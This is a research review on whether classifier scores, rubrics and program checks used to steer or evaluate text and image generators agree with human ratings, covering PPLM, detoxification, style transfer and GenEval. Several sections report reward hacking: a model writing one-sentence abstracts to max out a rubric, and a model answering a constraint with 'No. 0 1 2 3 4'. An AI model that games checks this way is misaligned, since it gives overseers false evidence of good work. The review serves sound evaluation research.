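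Another test, on sentiment alone, is harder to interpret. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one classifier scored inversion at 50% and another at 92%. Bing and Shao attribute the higher score to a classifier that labels degraded text positive by default. But that classifier was also right on 83% of the texts with a negative target, and a positive default would have made it wrong on nearly all of them. The text was poor, with a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text generated from a real review's code. Some sentiment words may still have survived.

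As an independent check, Claude Opus 4.7 rated 20 texts per method from the smaller GPT-2 on sentiment, cuisine and tense. Inverted texts matched an average of 0.80 out of three attributes, below the 1.2 expected from guessing, and none was a fluent review. Texts from the prior matched an average of 2.45, and all 20 were fluent. The sample is small and no people rated the texts, but the gap is too wide for the sample size to explain.

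### Internal and external accuracy

Less extreme optimization produces readable text and a smaller gap between scorers. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, steered text by replacing one word at a time. The method was more likely to keep a replacement if it improved a combined score for fluency and the target attribute. They reported the accuracy of the guiding, or internal, classifier alongside that of an external one, and scored PPLM's text with the same two classifiers. These are the results for sentiment:

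| Length in tokens | Mix and Match: internal | Mix and Match: external | PPLM: internal | PPLM: external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 | 93.8% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |

The internal classifier, which guided Mix and Match, scores that method's text 25 to 30 points higher than the external classifier does. It also scores PPLM's text 13 to 17 points higher, though it didn't guide PPLM, so it seems to give higher scores in general. Subtracting that difference leaves roughly 12 to 16 points that guidance may have added. The external scores could still be too high, because both classifiers are versions of the language model BERT trained on Yelp reviews and probably share some errors.

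Human rewrites are a useful comparison because nobody optimized them against either classifier. When people rewrote Yelp sentences to reverse their sentiment, the internal classifier labeled 83.7% of the rewrites with the target sentiment, and the external one labeled 85.6%. For the more strongly guided version of Mix and Match, the figures were 97.5% and 90.0%. Mix and Match therefore scored about 14 points above the human rewrites on the classifier that guided it and about 4 points above them on the external one.

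In another task, the system had to rewrite sentences so that a character seemed more or less active, for example by changing "wish" to "pursue". Mireshghallah and colleagues guided it with a classifier, a count of verbs from a word list, or both, and the result reversed depending on which they used.

| Guide | Classifier accuracy | Word-list accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 96.5% | 69.0% |
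| Word list | 23.1% | 86.0% |
| Both | 90.2% | 89.4% |

The version guided by both scorers scores highest on the word list, slightly above the version guided by the word list alone. On the other scorer, the version guided by that scorer alone scores highest. Guiding with both produces high scores on both measures, but then neither is an independent check.

### When prompts change the text

A guiding classifier can also fail without heavy optimization, because the text it judges differs from its training data. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes filtering in these terms. The Bayes' rule behind PPLM also describes filtering, but the classifier learns its estimate of p(a | x) from other text. Each new prompt changes p(x), so the classifier may be accurate on its training data but inaccurate on the model's replies.

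Their example is a toxicity classifier trained on an internet forum where toxic posts contain more grammatical errors. The classifier may learn to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. A language model writes grammatically, so its toxic replies pass the filter. The classifier would then report almost no toxicity in the filtered text, since the remaining toxic replies are the ones it can't detect.

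Zheng and colleagues tested an exaggerated version of this. They used GPT-3 to add mistakes to toxic comments in the training data and to non-toxic comments in the test data. An ordinary classifier labeled only about 6% of the test comments correctly, far below chance, because it had learned to treat mistakes as a sign of toxicity. Training methods designed to make classifiers ignore such unstable clues raised this to 16% at best.

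On real GPT-3 output, the widely used toxicity classifier Perspective API had a kappa of 0.36 with human labels when the prompts came from web text, and 0.15 when the prompts asked for statements by people of various professions in heated conversations. The methods for ignoring unstable clues brought no significant improvement on either set unless Zheng and colleagues tuned them on labeled samples of the text they would be used on, which requires the kind of human labeling that a classifier is supposed to make unnecessary.

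### Rubrics and program checks

Replacing a classifier with a list of explicit requirements doesn't prevent the problem. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write synthetic biology abstracts with eight specified features, such as the organism, the type of data and the goal of the research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extracted the features from each text, and the share of these features that matched the request was the reward in reinforcement learning.

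The model learned to write one sentence instead of an abstract. In one case it wrote only that researchers had tested whether a form of synaptic plasticity persists in *Drosophila* larvae under certain conditions, and scored 8 out of 8. The rubric checked each feature separately, and mentioning fruit flies was enough to establish that the study relied on animal replicates. The rubric did not require methods, results or a normal length. During training, the score for matching features rose while MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles real text overall, fell sharply.

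Hu and colleagues fixed this by also training the model on abstracts written by the original model. For each request, they generated several abstracts and kept the one that best matched the features. The final model matched the features about as well as the one that wrote single sentences, and its text still resembled real abstracts. But Gemini both supplied the reward and measured the result, so the exact gain in control is uncertain. Two Gemini runs on the same texts agreed on only 84% of the features, so selecting the best match could favor abstracts that Gemini scored too high by chance.

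A program that checks a formal constraint makes far fewer mistakes, but it can still reward bad answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied IFBench, a benchmark that adds constraints to ordinary requests and uses a program to check them. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request for an explanation with a reply that LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required the reply to contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program correctly marked the constraint as met, but the judges rated the reply 2.00.

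Training on such checks makes these replies more common. Across five model configurations, reinforcement learning with the program's result as the reward raised the average constraint score from 27.0% to 44.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The rating fell most, by 2.05 points, among replies that had failed the check before training and passed it afterward, which a constraint score counts as improvements. The quality ratings come from language models and contain errors, but a reader is unlikely to dispute them in a case like the five numbers.

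Yoon and colleagues first tried to repair the reward by adding a bonus for replies that the original model assigned a high probability when given the request without its constraints. This created a new way to game the reward. The smallest model produced long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Its average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

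A limited bonus worked better. A reply earned it only if its probability was between those of two answers by the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. Replies above that range earned no reward at all. Averaged over the five configurations, the constraint score rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59. The increase in the constraint score was less than half the original gain.

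### Better text, unreliable score

Guidance by a classifier can still be useful. Human raters found the target attribute more often in PPLM's text than in unsteered text, and detoxification methods do reduce toxicity, though by less than their classifier scores suggest. Mix and Match beat PPLM by 7 to 8 points on the external sentiment classifier. People also preferred its text to PPLM's for fluency at 12 and 20 tokens, although not at 50, so it was not simply producing nonsense that scored well on its own classifier. In the best-of-16 example, the kept output is still better than average by 1.25. The mistake in cases like these is to report the guide's score as the result.

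Stronger guidance can still make the text worse. Gao and colleagues tested this with reward models, which score how good an answer is and often guide reinforcement learning. A large "gold" model took the place of human judges, and its preferences served to train smaller models that then guided the choice of answers. When they picked the best of n answers by a smaller model's score, the gold score followed this curve:

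gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here α and β depend on the guiding model, and d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The guiding model's own score keeps rising, so it doesn't show when the gold score has peaked.

If merit and error were independent and normally distributed, noise alone would not cause the fall, because more selection would always bring some real gain, as in the table of best-of-n results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong. When extreme errors are common enough, optimizing the measure can harm the goal.

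More training data for the guide allows more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain rises roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used for training. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. Their experiments used a large model in place of people, so they establish the shape of the curve better than the point at which human readers would notice a decline. Finding that point for a particular steering method requires scores from something other than its guide.

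## Sentiment, topic and style: classifier scores beside human ratings

Researchers usually replace the guiding classifier's score with an external classifier's score. To test whether that score measures what readers perceive, they must have the external classifier and human readers rate the same outputs. Most studies that did this date from before 2025 and steered models that are now obsolete. They no longer show how well models can be steered, but they are still good evidence about classifiers.

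### Seven systems, two sets of scores

Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 toward positive or negative sentiment from 15 openings such as "The potato". Human raters and a classifier trained on IMDB movie reviews scored the results. Their method, PPLM, both alters activations and picks the best of several samples, so they tested each step separately. They also tested three other methods: CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to follow control codes; a GPT-2 tuned with reinforcement learning (RL) to write text that people find positive; and weighted decoding, which multiplies each candidate word's probability by a classifier's score.

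| System | People | External classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| Best of several unsteered samples | 41.5% | 62.2% |
| PPLM, altered activations only | 39.6% | 64.4% |
| Full PPLM | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| RL-tuned GPT-2 (positive target only) | 13.3% | 77.8% |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% |

The classifier's score is 5 to 64 points higher than the human rating for every system. Much of that gap comes from the protocol. Raters saw two texts at a time and chose the one with more of the target sentiment, but they could also answer "both" or "neither". A two-way classifier has to label every text positive or negative, including an unsteered sample that moves from grilled chicken to a city development plan.

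For unsteered text, the classifier's lack of a neutral option explains nearly the whole gap between its scores and the human ratings. Raters found negative sentiment in 34.8% of unsteered texts and positive sentiment in 3.7%, which leaves about 61.5% with neither. Suppose a classifier labels all the emotional texts correctly, calls a share q of the neutral ones negative, and calls the rest positive. It scores 34.8 + 61.5q on the negative target and 3.7 + 61.5(1 − q) on the positive one. The average is 50% for any q, close to the real classifier's 52.2%.

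Steered text contains less neutral material, so the protocol explains less of the gap between classifier scores and human ratings. If all the texts that people rejected were neutral and the classifier split them evenly between positive and negative, full PPLM would score 87% and CTRL 88%, but they scored 79% and 97%. CTRL's higher-than-expected score may be due to chance, since it produced only 30 texts. It may also be because CTRL's texts resemble the classifier's training data, since Dathathri and colleagues controlled sentiment with a code for reviews with a high or low rating.

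The RL-tuned model has the largest gap between classifier score and human rating, and it was the only system tested on the positive target alone. A classifier that tends to call neutral text positive raises scores on the positive target and lowers them equally on the negative one. These effects cancel out for the other systems, which were tested on both targets, but the RL-tuned model gets only the increase. If the classifier called 70% of neutral text positive, a model that wrote only neutral text would score 70% on the positive target and 30% on the negative one, for an average of 50%.

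The human figure for this RL-tuned model, 13.3%, is also doubtful. It makes the model look worse than unsteered GPT-2, although unsteered GPT-2 scored only 3.7% on the positive target. A more detailed table in the same paper gives the RL-tuned model 26.7%. The 13.3% may come from averaging that figure with a zero for the negative target, which was not tested.

Raters compared each of the three rival methods only with full PPLM, and full PPLM's own score was 61.1% when compared with weighted decoding but 84.4% when compared with the RL-tuned model. Ten-point differences between systems in the human ratings are therefore not very informative.

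The Spearman correlations here are new calculations from the table, not published results. The correlation between classifier scores and human ratings is 0.59 over all seven systems and 0.93 without the RL-tuned model. Among the other six systems, the classifier orders 13 of the 15 pairs as people do, ties one, and reverses one in which the human scores are less than two points apart. It reverses four of the six pairs that include the RL-tuned model. One human figure is uncertain, and with its alternative value of 26.7%, the correlation over all seven systems would be 0.85.

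### The same kind of classifier on Yelp and Amazon

*Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) compared seven systems that rewrite a sentence to change its sentiment or style while keeping its content. The systems had to reverse the sentiment of Yelp business reviews and Amazon product reviews, and make plain image captions romantic or humorous. Paid raters scored 400 rewrites per system and dataset from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the target sentiment or style. A classifier for each dataset, trained on the same texts as the systems, also labeled the outputs.

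| System | Yelp: people | Yelp: classifier | Amazon: people | Amazon: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleEmbedding | 2.1 | 8.7% | 2.8 | 43.3% |
| MultiDecoder | 3.0 | 47.6% | 2.8 | 68.3% |
| CrossAligned | 3.5 | 73.7% | 2.9 | 74.1% |
| TemplateBased | 3.9 | 81.7% | 3.1 | 68.7% |
| DeleteOnly | 3.9 | 85.7% | 3.2 | 45.6% |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | 4.0 | 88.7% | 3.4 | 48.0% |
| RetrieveOnly | 4.2 | 95.4% | 3.1 | 70.3% |

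The rank correlation between classifier scores and human ratings was 0.99 on Yelp and 0.98 on the captions, but −0.04 on Amazon. With only seven systems, the 95% interval around the Amazon figure is wide, from roughly −0.77 to 0.74, but it still excludes the values on the other two datasets.

Li and colleagues read the Amazon outputs and found that some kinds of product attract mostly good reviews and others mostly bad ones, so the classifier could learn to predict sentiment from the product. A good rewrite keeps the product and reverses the sentiment, which creates combinations that were rare in the training data. For example, DeleteOnly turned a recommendation of a "cute case" into advice against it.

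The table fits this explanation fairly well. On Amazon, people rated DeleteOnly and DeleteAndRetrieve highest, but the classifier scored both below 50%. CrossAligned got the highest classifier score, and raters considered it the worst of the seven systems at keeping the original content. When a system leaves out the product, it also removes the misleading clue. TemplateBased is an exception, since it kept the content well and still scored 69%. Of the ten pairs of systems that the classifier ordered wrongly on Amazon, eight include DeleteOnly or DeleteAndRetrieve.

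The Amazon systems were also harder to tell apart, because their human ratings ranged only from 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 on Yelp. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) found that automatic scores agree less with people when the comparison includes only the few best or the few worst systems. But closeness alone would shuffle the order at random, which would not usually push the two best systems almost to the bottom.

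### Correlations on single texts

Classifier scores appear to match human ratings less closely when researchers compare single texts instead of system averages. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, had three raters score 244 Yelp rewrites from each of three systems. Two common classifiers' scores for the target sentiment had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.54 with the human ratings, so each accounted for a little under 30% of the variation in those ratings.

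Mir and colleagues proposed measuring how much the classifier's style probabilities change between the original sentence and the rewrite. They used Earth Mover's Distance, the least "work" needed to turn one probability distribution into another, and made it negative if the text moved away from the target style. With only two styles, the score is the change in the target style's probability. A rewrite that raises the probability of positive sentiment from 5% to 45% scores 0.40, although the classifier still labels it negative.

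The correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.56, a gain smaller than the margins of about 0.045 that Mir and colleagues give for each figure. The rating task also favored the new measure, because raters scored how much the style differed between original and rewrite, not whether the rewrite had the target sentiment.

Ke and colleagues tested open-ended text with 360 sentiment-steered and 960 topic-steered outputs from four systems, including PPLM and CTRL. Their topic classifier was 91.5% accurate on held-out news items from its own dataset, but its scores on the steered texts had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with human ratings of topic.

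Their own metric, CTRLEval, needs no labeled training data. It adds a sentence with a blank, such as "It was ___", after the text and compares the probabilities that a language model gives to "good" and "bad", or to the names of topics, for filling the blank. It combines the results of 24 such prompts for sentiment, each with three pairs of answer words, and 32 prompts for topic. Its scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.29 for sentiment and 0.52 for topic (the rank correlations were 0.30 and 0.40). These correlations were higher than the classifier's but left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

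Disagreement among the raters explains little of this. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for several raters, was 0.626 for sentiment and 0.622 for topics. Each text had five ratings, and averaging them removes much of the noise. If we treat alpha as the reliability r of a single rating, the average of five has a reliability of 5r / (1 + 4r), or about 0.89. A perfect metric could then reach a correlation of √0.89, or about 0.94. The true maximum may be a little lower, because Ke and colleagues discarded raters who failed a quality check, which tends to raise agreement.

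A more recent study, *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), used sentiment rewrites in English and in Hindi and Bengali, which this literature rarely covers. The rewrites came from newer generators (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral) and older fine-tuned models. The table gives each measure's correlation with human ratings of style, with the rank correlation in brackets.

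| Measure | English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | 0.51 (0.49) | 0.61 (0.61) | 0.57 (0.57) |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.51 (0.43) | 0.66 (0.57) | 0.59 (0.52) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 (0.40) | 0.69 (0.67) | 0.62 (0.64) |
| Hybrid of three measures | 0.69 (0.40) | 0.71 (0.67) | 0.62 (0.64) |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 (0.81) | 0.87 (0.84) | 0.82 (0.83) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.16 (0.17) | −0.11 (−0.10) | −0.17 (−0.15) |

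Jensen–Shannon divergence is a distributional measure of how far the rewrite has shifted from the original sentence, so larger changes score higher. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that such measures match human ratings better than the classifier's label does. In Hindi and Bengali, both the ordinary and rank correlations support this. In English, the ordinary correlation supports it, but the divergence has a worse rank correlation with human ratings than the label does. A few rewrites that barely changed the original and were rated as clear failures could produce this pattern, since they would raise the ordinary correlation without helping to rank the rest.

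Mukherjee and colleagues call the hybrid an "oracle" because they tuned its weights on the same human ratings they tested it on, yet it gained almost nothing over divergence alone. GPT-4 did far better than everything else, but the small Llama model's results show that not every language model is a good judge. The Llama model's correlations rose to between 0.31 and 0.50 when it gave a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating. For rewrites meant to remove toxicity, the classifier's label had a correlation of only 0.36 in English and 0.38 in Hindi.

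### Emotions and personal style

Positive and negative sentiment are easier categories than most attributes people now steer. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors for six emotions to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, at eight strengths including zero. Ten people rated each text, scoring every emotion separately from 0 to 7, and 190 people took part in all. An emotion classifier scored the same texts.

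For most emotions, human ratings and classifier scores moved in the same direction. Between zero and full steering strength, the average human rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear, while the classifier's scores rose from 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0. Neither measure showed any real effect for surprise. For anger, human ratings rose from 0.91 to 3.10, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, and its disgust score on the same texts rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. A control success rate based on the classifier's top label would probably count as failures many texts that people found angry.

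Part of this again comes from the protocol. The classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1, so a text that is both angry and disgusted splits its score, while people could rate both emotions highly. The probabilities also don't measure intensity. A text that expresses only mild disgust can get a high probability, which may be why the classifier's scores came close to the maximum when the human average was still below 5 out of 7. But the classifier was only 66% accurate on a standard test set, so some of the confusion is probably ordinary error.

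How well a text imitates a particular writer is even harder to score. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, had models rewrite texts in the style of a sample, in ten languages, and compared 32 automatic measures with the ratings of three people per text. Style was the hardest of the four qualities they tested. The best rank correlation was about 0.40 for style and 0.76 for detecting content that had leaked in from the sample. On pairs of rewrites where people clearly preferred one style, the best kappa was 0.52, while strong judges reached 0.90 or more on leaked content. The raters agreed with each other on style fairly well, with an alpha of 0.76.

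Jangra and de Wynter also object to correlation as the test. They trained a small model to predict the human rating from each measure, separately for each language, and scored its errors on texts it had not seen:

quality = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E_H)

Here E is the average error of the prediction, E₀ is the error from always guessing the average rating, and E_H is the error of one human rater in predicting the other two. A quality of 0 means that the measure predicts no better than guessing the average, and 1 means that it predicts as well as a human rater. LaBSE, which compares the general meaning of two texts, had a quality of 0.43, level with the best single measure, even though its average rank correlation with style was only 0.07. The average was low because the correlation was positive in most languages but strongly negative in Frisian and Japanese. All the measures combined had a quality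 of 0.78.

This is an improvement, but it required about 1,000 human-rated pairs of texts in each language. It also shows that a measure can predict ratings of style without detecting style. Similarity of meaning presumably predicts the ratings because it correlates with style in these models' rewrites, and that correlation might not hold for a new model.

### How often anyone checks

Many researchers have reported classifier scores without comparing them with human ratings. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers from leading conferences. Of these, 77 used an automatic measure of style, 21 had no human evaluation, and 33 relied on at least one measure that nobody had compared with human ratings. Researchers had made that comparison for 14 of the 23 measures of style strength.

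Even 14 is a generous count, because Ostheimer and colleagues treated a measure as validated for every task if someone had validated it for one, which they acknowledge is problematic. The Amazon result shows the problem, since the same type of classifier that ranked systems almost perfectly on Yelp failed there.

The human evaluations were nearly as hard to check. Of the 68 papers that included one, only five released the ratings and only one described the procedure adequately. Just three of the 89 papers reported statistically significant results. The review covers work up to 2023, and current practice may be better.

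### When a classifier gets the ranking right

Good evidence supports the main defense of classifiers, which is that they often rank methods correctly even when their scores are wrong. Classifiers ordered the systems almost exactly as people did on Yelp and on the image captions, and PPLM's classifier did nearly as well on six of its seven systems. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) compared five systems that change the formality of a text in each of four languages, giving 40 pairs of systems. Models trained to predict formality on a scale ordered 35 of the pairs as people did, more than ordinary classifiers did.

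In the same study, perplexity correlated well with human fluency ratings of single sentences but ordered only 22 of the 40 pairs correctly, barely better than guessing.

The defense depends on the classifier making similar errors on every system, and PPLM's figures show that it may not. For the RL-tuned model, the higher human score was 26.7%, while the classifier's was 77.8%. Even if the classifier accepted every text that people accepted, it must also have accepted about 70% of those they rejected. On unsteered GPT-2, it accepted 52.2% of all texts, so it accepted at most 65% of those that people rejected. The small samples and the positive-only test may account for part of the difference.

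The RL-tuned model's text was also visibly unusual, with a perplexity of 217 compared with 32 to 47 for all the other systems. A researcher could have noticed this without human ratings of sentiment, and it would have been a good reason to collect some. On Amazon, the systems that the classifier and human raters ranked differently had no such warning sign. DeleteOnly and DeleteAndRetrieve wrote fairly grammatical sentences and kept the content, and the classifier misjudged them because they succeeded at the task.

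Moderate classifier errors are unlikely to change a ranking when the systems' scores are far apart, but published comparisons often involve methods that differ by only a few points. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026), two of three sentiment classifiers scored the method GeDi above Prior CTG, and the third scored it below. Using several classifiers reveals such disagreements with little extra work. It would not reveal an error they all share, which is likely if they were all trained on reviews in which the product predicts whether the review is positive. To catch a shared error, people have to rate some outputs from each system, including the one the classifiers rank last.

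## Toxicity and images: fixed scorers applied to changed generators

Researchers usually check a scorer against human ratings once, on outputs from the generators available at the time, and may then rely on it for years. Even if the scorer stays the same, its agreement with human ratings can fall, because steering or replacing a generator changes the texts or images it scores.

When a detoxification method makes toxic texts rarer, a smaller share of the texts that a toxicity classifier flags are toxic, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 texts are toxic, the classifier flags 90 of them and 18 harmless texts, so 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts in 1,000, the classifier flags 9 of them and about 20 harmless texts, so only 31% of the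 flagged texts are toxic. The error rates can also change, for example if the method removes crude insults, which are easy to recognize, and leaves subtler ones.

### Detoxified models and the Perspective API

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied this on models that are now obsolete. Their main scorer was the Perspective API, a classifier that the Google unit Jigsaw trained on online comments. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

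They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and then tried to detoxify it. One method filtered the training data by Perspective score, and the strictest threshold, 0.05, removed 78% of the documents. Another filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping when a separate BERT classifier scored one below 0.01. If none scored that low, the method kept the lowest-scoring one. They also tried PPLM and combinations of these methods.

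The human ratings covered 300 continuations from each version of the model. High Perspective scores were rare after detoxification, so the sample included extra high-scoring texts and the averages were weighted to compensate. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text, judging whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. The human score is the share of raters who called the continuation toxic or very toxic, leaving out anyone who was unsure. Raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

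The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective, and the rank correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings.

| Detoxification method | Toxic prompts with a flagged continuation | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 80% | 0.59 |
| Filtered output | 29% | 0.35 |
| Filtered training data (strictest) | 24% | 0.30 |
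| Filtered training data and output | 5% | 0.17 |
| All three | 8% | 0.49 |

Average human toxicity ratings fell largely in step with average Perspective scores, so detoxification worked. But after the strongest interventions, raters considered most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

The correlations mostly fit this picture. With 300 texts per version, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.17 is too large to be chance. PPLM runs against the trend, perhaps because it removed so little toxicity that the easy cases remained. The combination of all three methods doesn't fit either, but it left only three texts in the highest score band.

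These results can't show whether high Perspective scores became less trustworthy because toxic text became rarer or because Perspective's error rates changed. Rarer toxic text would make a larger share of high scores false positives even if the error rates stayed the same. Filtering the training data by Perspective score also selects for text that Perspective scores low, whether or not that text is less toxic, and the same classifier then evaluates the model. Either way, once a model's scores are this low, a further reduction may only mean that it writes less of the harmless text that Perspective scores as toxic.

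### Text about and by minority groups

Much of that harmless text mentions minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest filtering of the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations above that score. One researcher read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

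Filtering also made the model worse at writing about these groups. Welbl and colleagues measured its loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Loss rose more on Wikipedia sentences about female actors than about male actors, and more for ethnic minorities than for European Americans. It rose most for Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted text about them best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than in the English associated with white Americans.

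Perspective also overstated a difference between the dialects. It flagged at least one of the strictly filtered model's continuations for 22% of the prompts that were tweets in African-American English, compared with 14% for the other dialect. Raters scored 100 continuations for each dialect and found average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. The Perspective figures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters' figures average single texts, so the two aren't directly equivalent. But the ratings don't support the idea that the African-American English prompts led to more toxic text.

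Loss can hide severe bias in a model with filtered output. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most:

−ln(ε) / n

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 0.046 per token. That is less than a fifth of the difference in loss between the 1.4-billion-parameter model and a 417-million-parameter one, so a researcher looking only at loss could easily miss it.

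### Comparing Perspective scores from different years

Perspective also changes, because its developers retrain it, often without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of about 100,000 web-text prompts that Welbl and colleagues had used. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the scores published in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. The texts were identical, so the whole difference came from the scorer.

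This matters because researchers often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers. Rescoring the same outputs from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only a few months earlier, lowered their average worst-case toxicity score from 33.2% to 23.6%. The older methods' scores also fell, by enough that UDDIA looked worse relative to them than it had in its own paper. Rankings of unsteered models changed too. On HELM, a public benchmark that had tested 37 models over about six months, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place for the share of toxic outputs.

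Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every method's text at the same time and publishing the scoring date. This makes comparisons consistent, but it doesn't show that the newer scores are closer to human judgment.

When one version of Perspective scores all the methods, it can still rank some of them in the same order as human raters. In *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024) steered GPT-2 away from toxicity with vectors computed separately for each prompt. On toxic prompts, their method's average worst-case toxicity score was 0.526, compared with 0.551 for DAPT, which trains the model further on nontoxic text, and 0.430 for GeDi, which uses a second model to change next-word probabilities. Human raters compared outputs for 50 prompts per pair of methods and put the three in the same order. On fluency, however,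 the raters preferred the new method to a rival steering method called SDVTR, even though SDVTR had the better perplexity (15.2 against 22.9).

Scoring a reply by itself can also miss toxicity that depends on the question. "Yes, this is common sense" is harmless by itself but toxic as an answer to a question about whether disabled people are a burden. For such cases, Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard, a language model that classifies the prompt and the reply together. They concluded that automatic scoring still missed some implicit toxicity.

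### GenEval and newer image generators

Image generators have improved so quickly that the same problem appears without any steering. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests them with 553 short prompts that ask for particular objects, numbers, colors and positions. An object detector looks for the requested objects in each image. It must be at least 30% confident to count an object as present, or 90% when the prompt specifies a number, because it tends to find too many at the lower threshold. A program checks positions by comparing the centers of the detected objects. To check a color, the program cuts out the object, grays out the background and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose the best-fitting color name. An image succeeds only if it passes every check.

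GenEval worked well at first. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 83% of 1,200 images, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88%. Two generators produced 800 of those images, and the other 400 came from a search of existing web images. Ghosh and colleagues already knew of some weak points, including overlapping objects, objects with holes in them, and clip art.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on eight generators released between 2022 and 2025, with three annotators per image. The last column of the table is a new calculation, explained below.

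| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval if its error rates were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 70.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 67.4% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 81.5% |
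| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 82.0% |

The gap grew from about 2 points to 17.7. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the images. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them. It recognized the dining table that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated but mislabeled Bagel's as a bench.

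However, much of the gap could arise even if the detector had not become less accurate. The last column assumes that GenEval always accepts 87% of correct images and 14% of incorrect ones. These two rates, chosen to fit the table, reproduce six of the eight scores to within two points. With fixed error rates, the undercount grows as generators improve, as the classify-and-count formula predicts. The exceptions are FLUX.1-dev and Gemini, whose scores are 4.5 and 6.6 points lower than fixed error rates would predict. On this estimate, about 11 points of Gemini's gap come from its high success rate, and the rest from images that the detector handles unusually badly. Other pairs of error rates could fit nearly as well, and only an image-by-image comparison for each generator would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

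The generator-specific part of the gap changes the ranking. People accepted Gemini's images 5.4 points more often than Bagel's, but GenEval scored Gemini 3.4 points lower. Both differences are larger than the two- or three-point gains that researchers often claim as progress on GenEval. In the study by Saaro and colleagues, a detector's error rates on animal-counting images also differed between generators.

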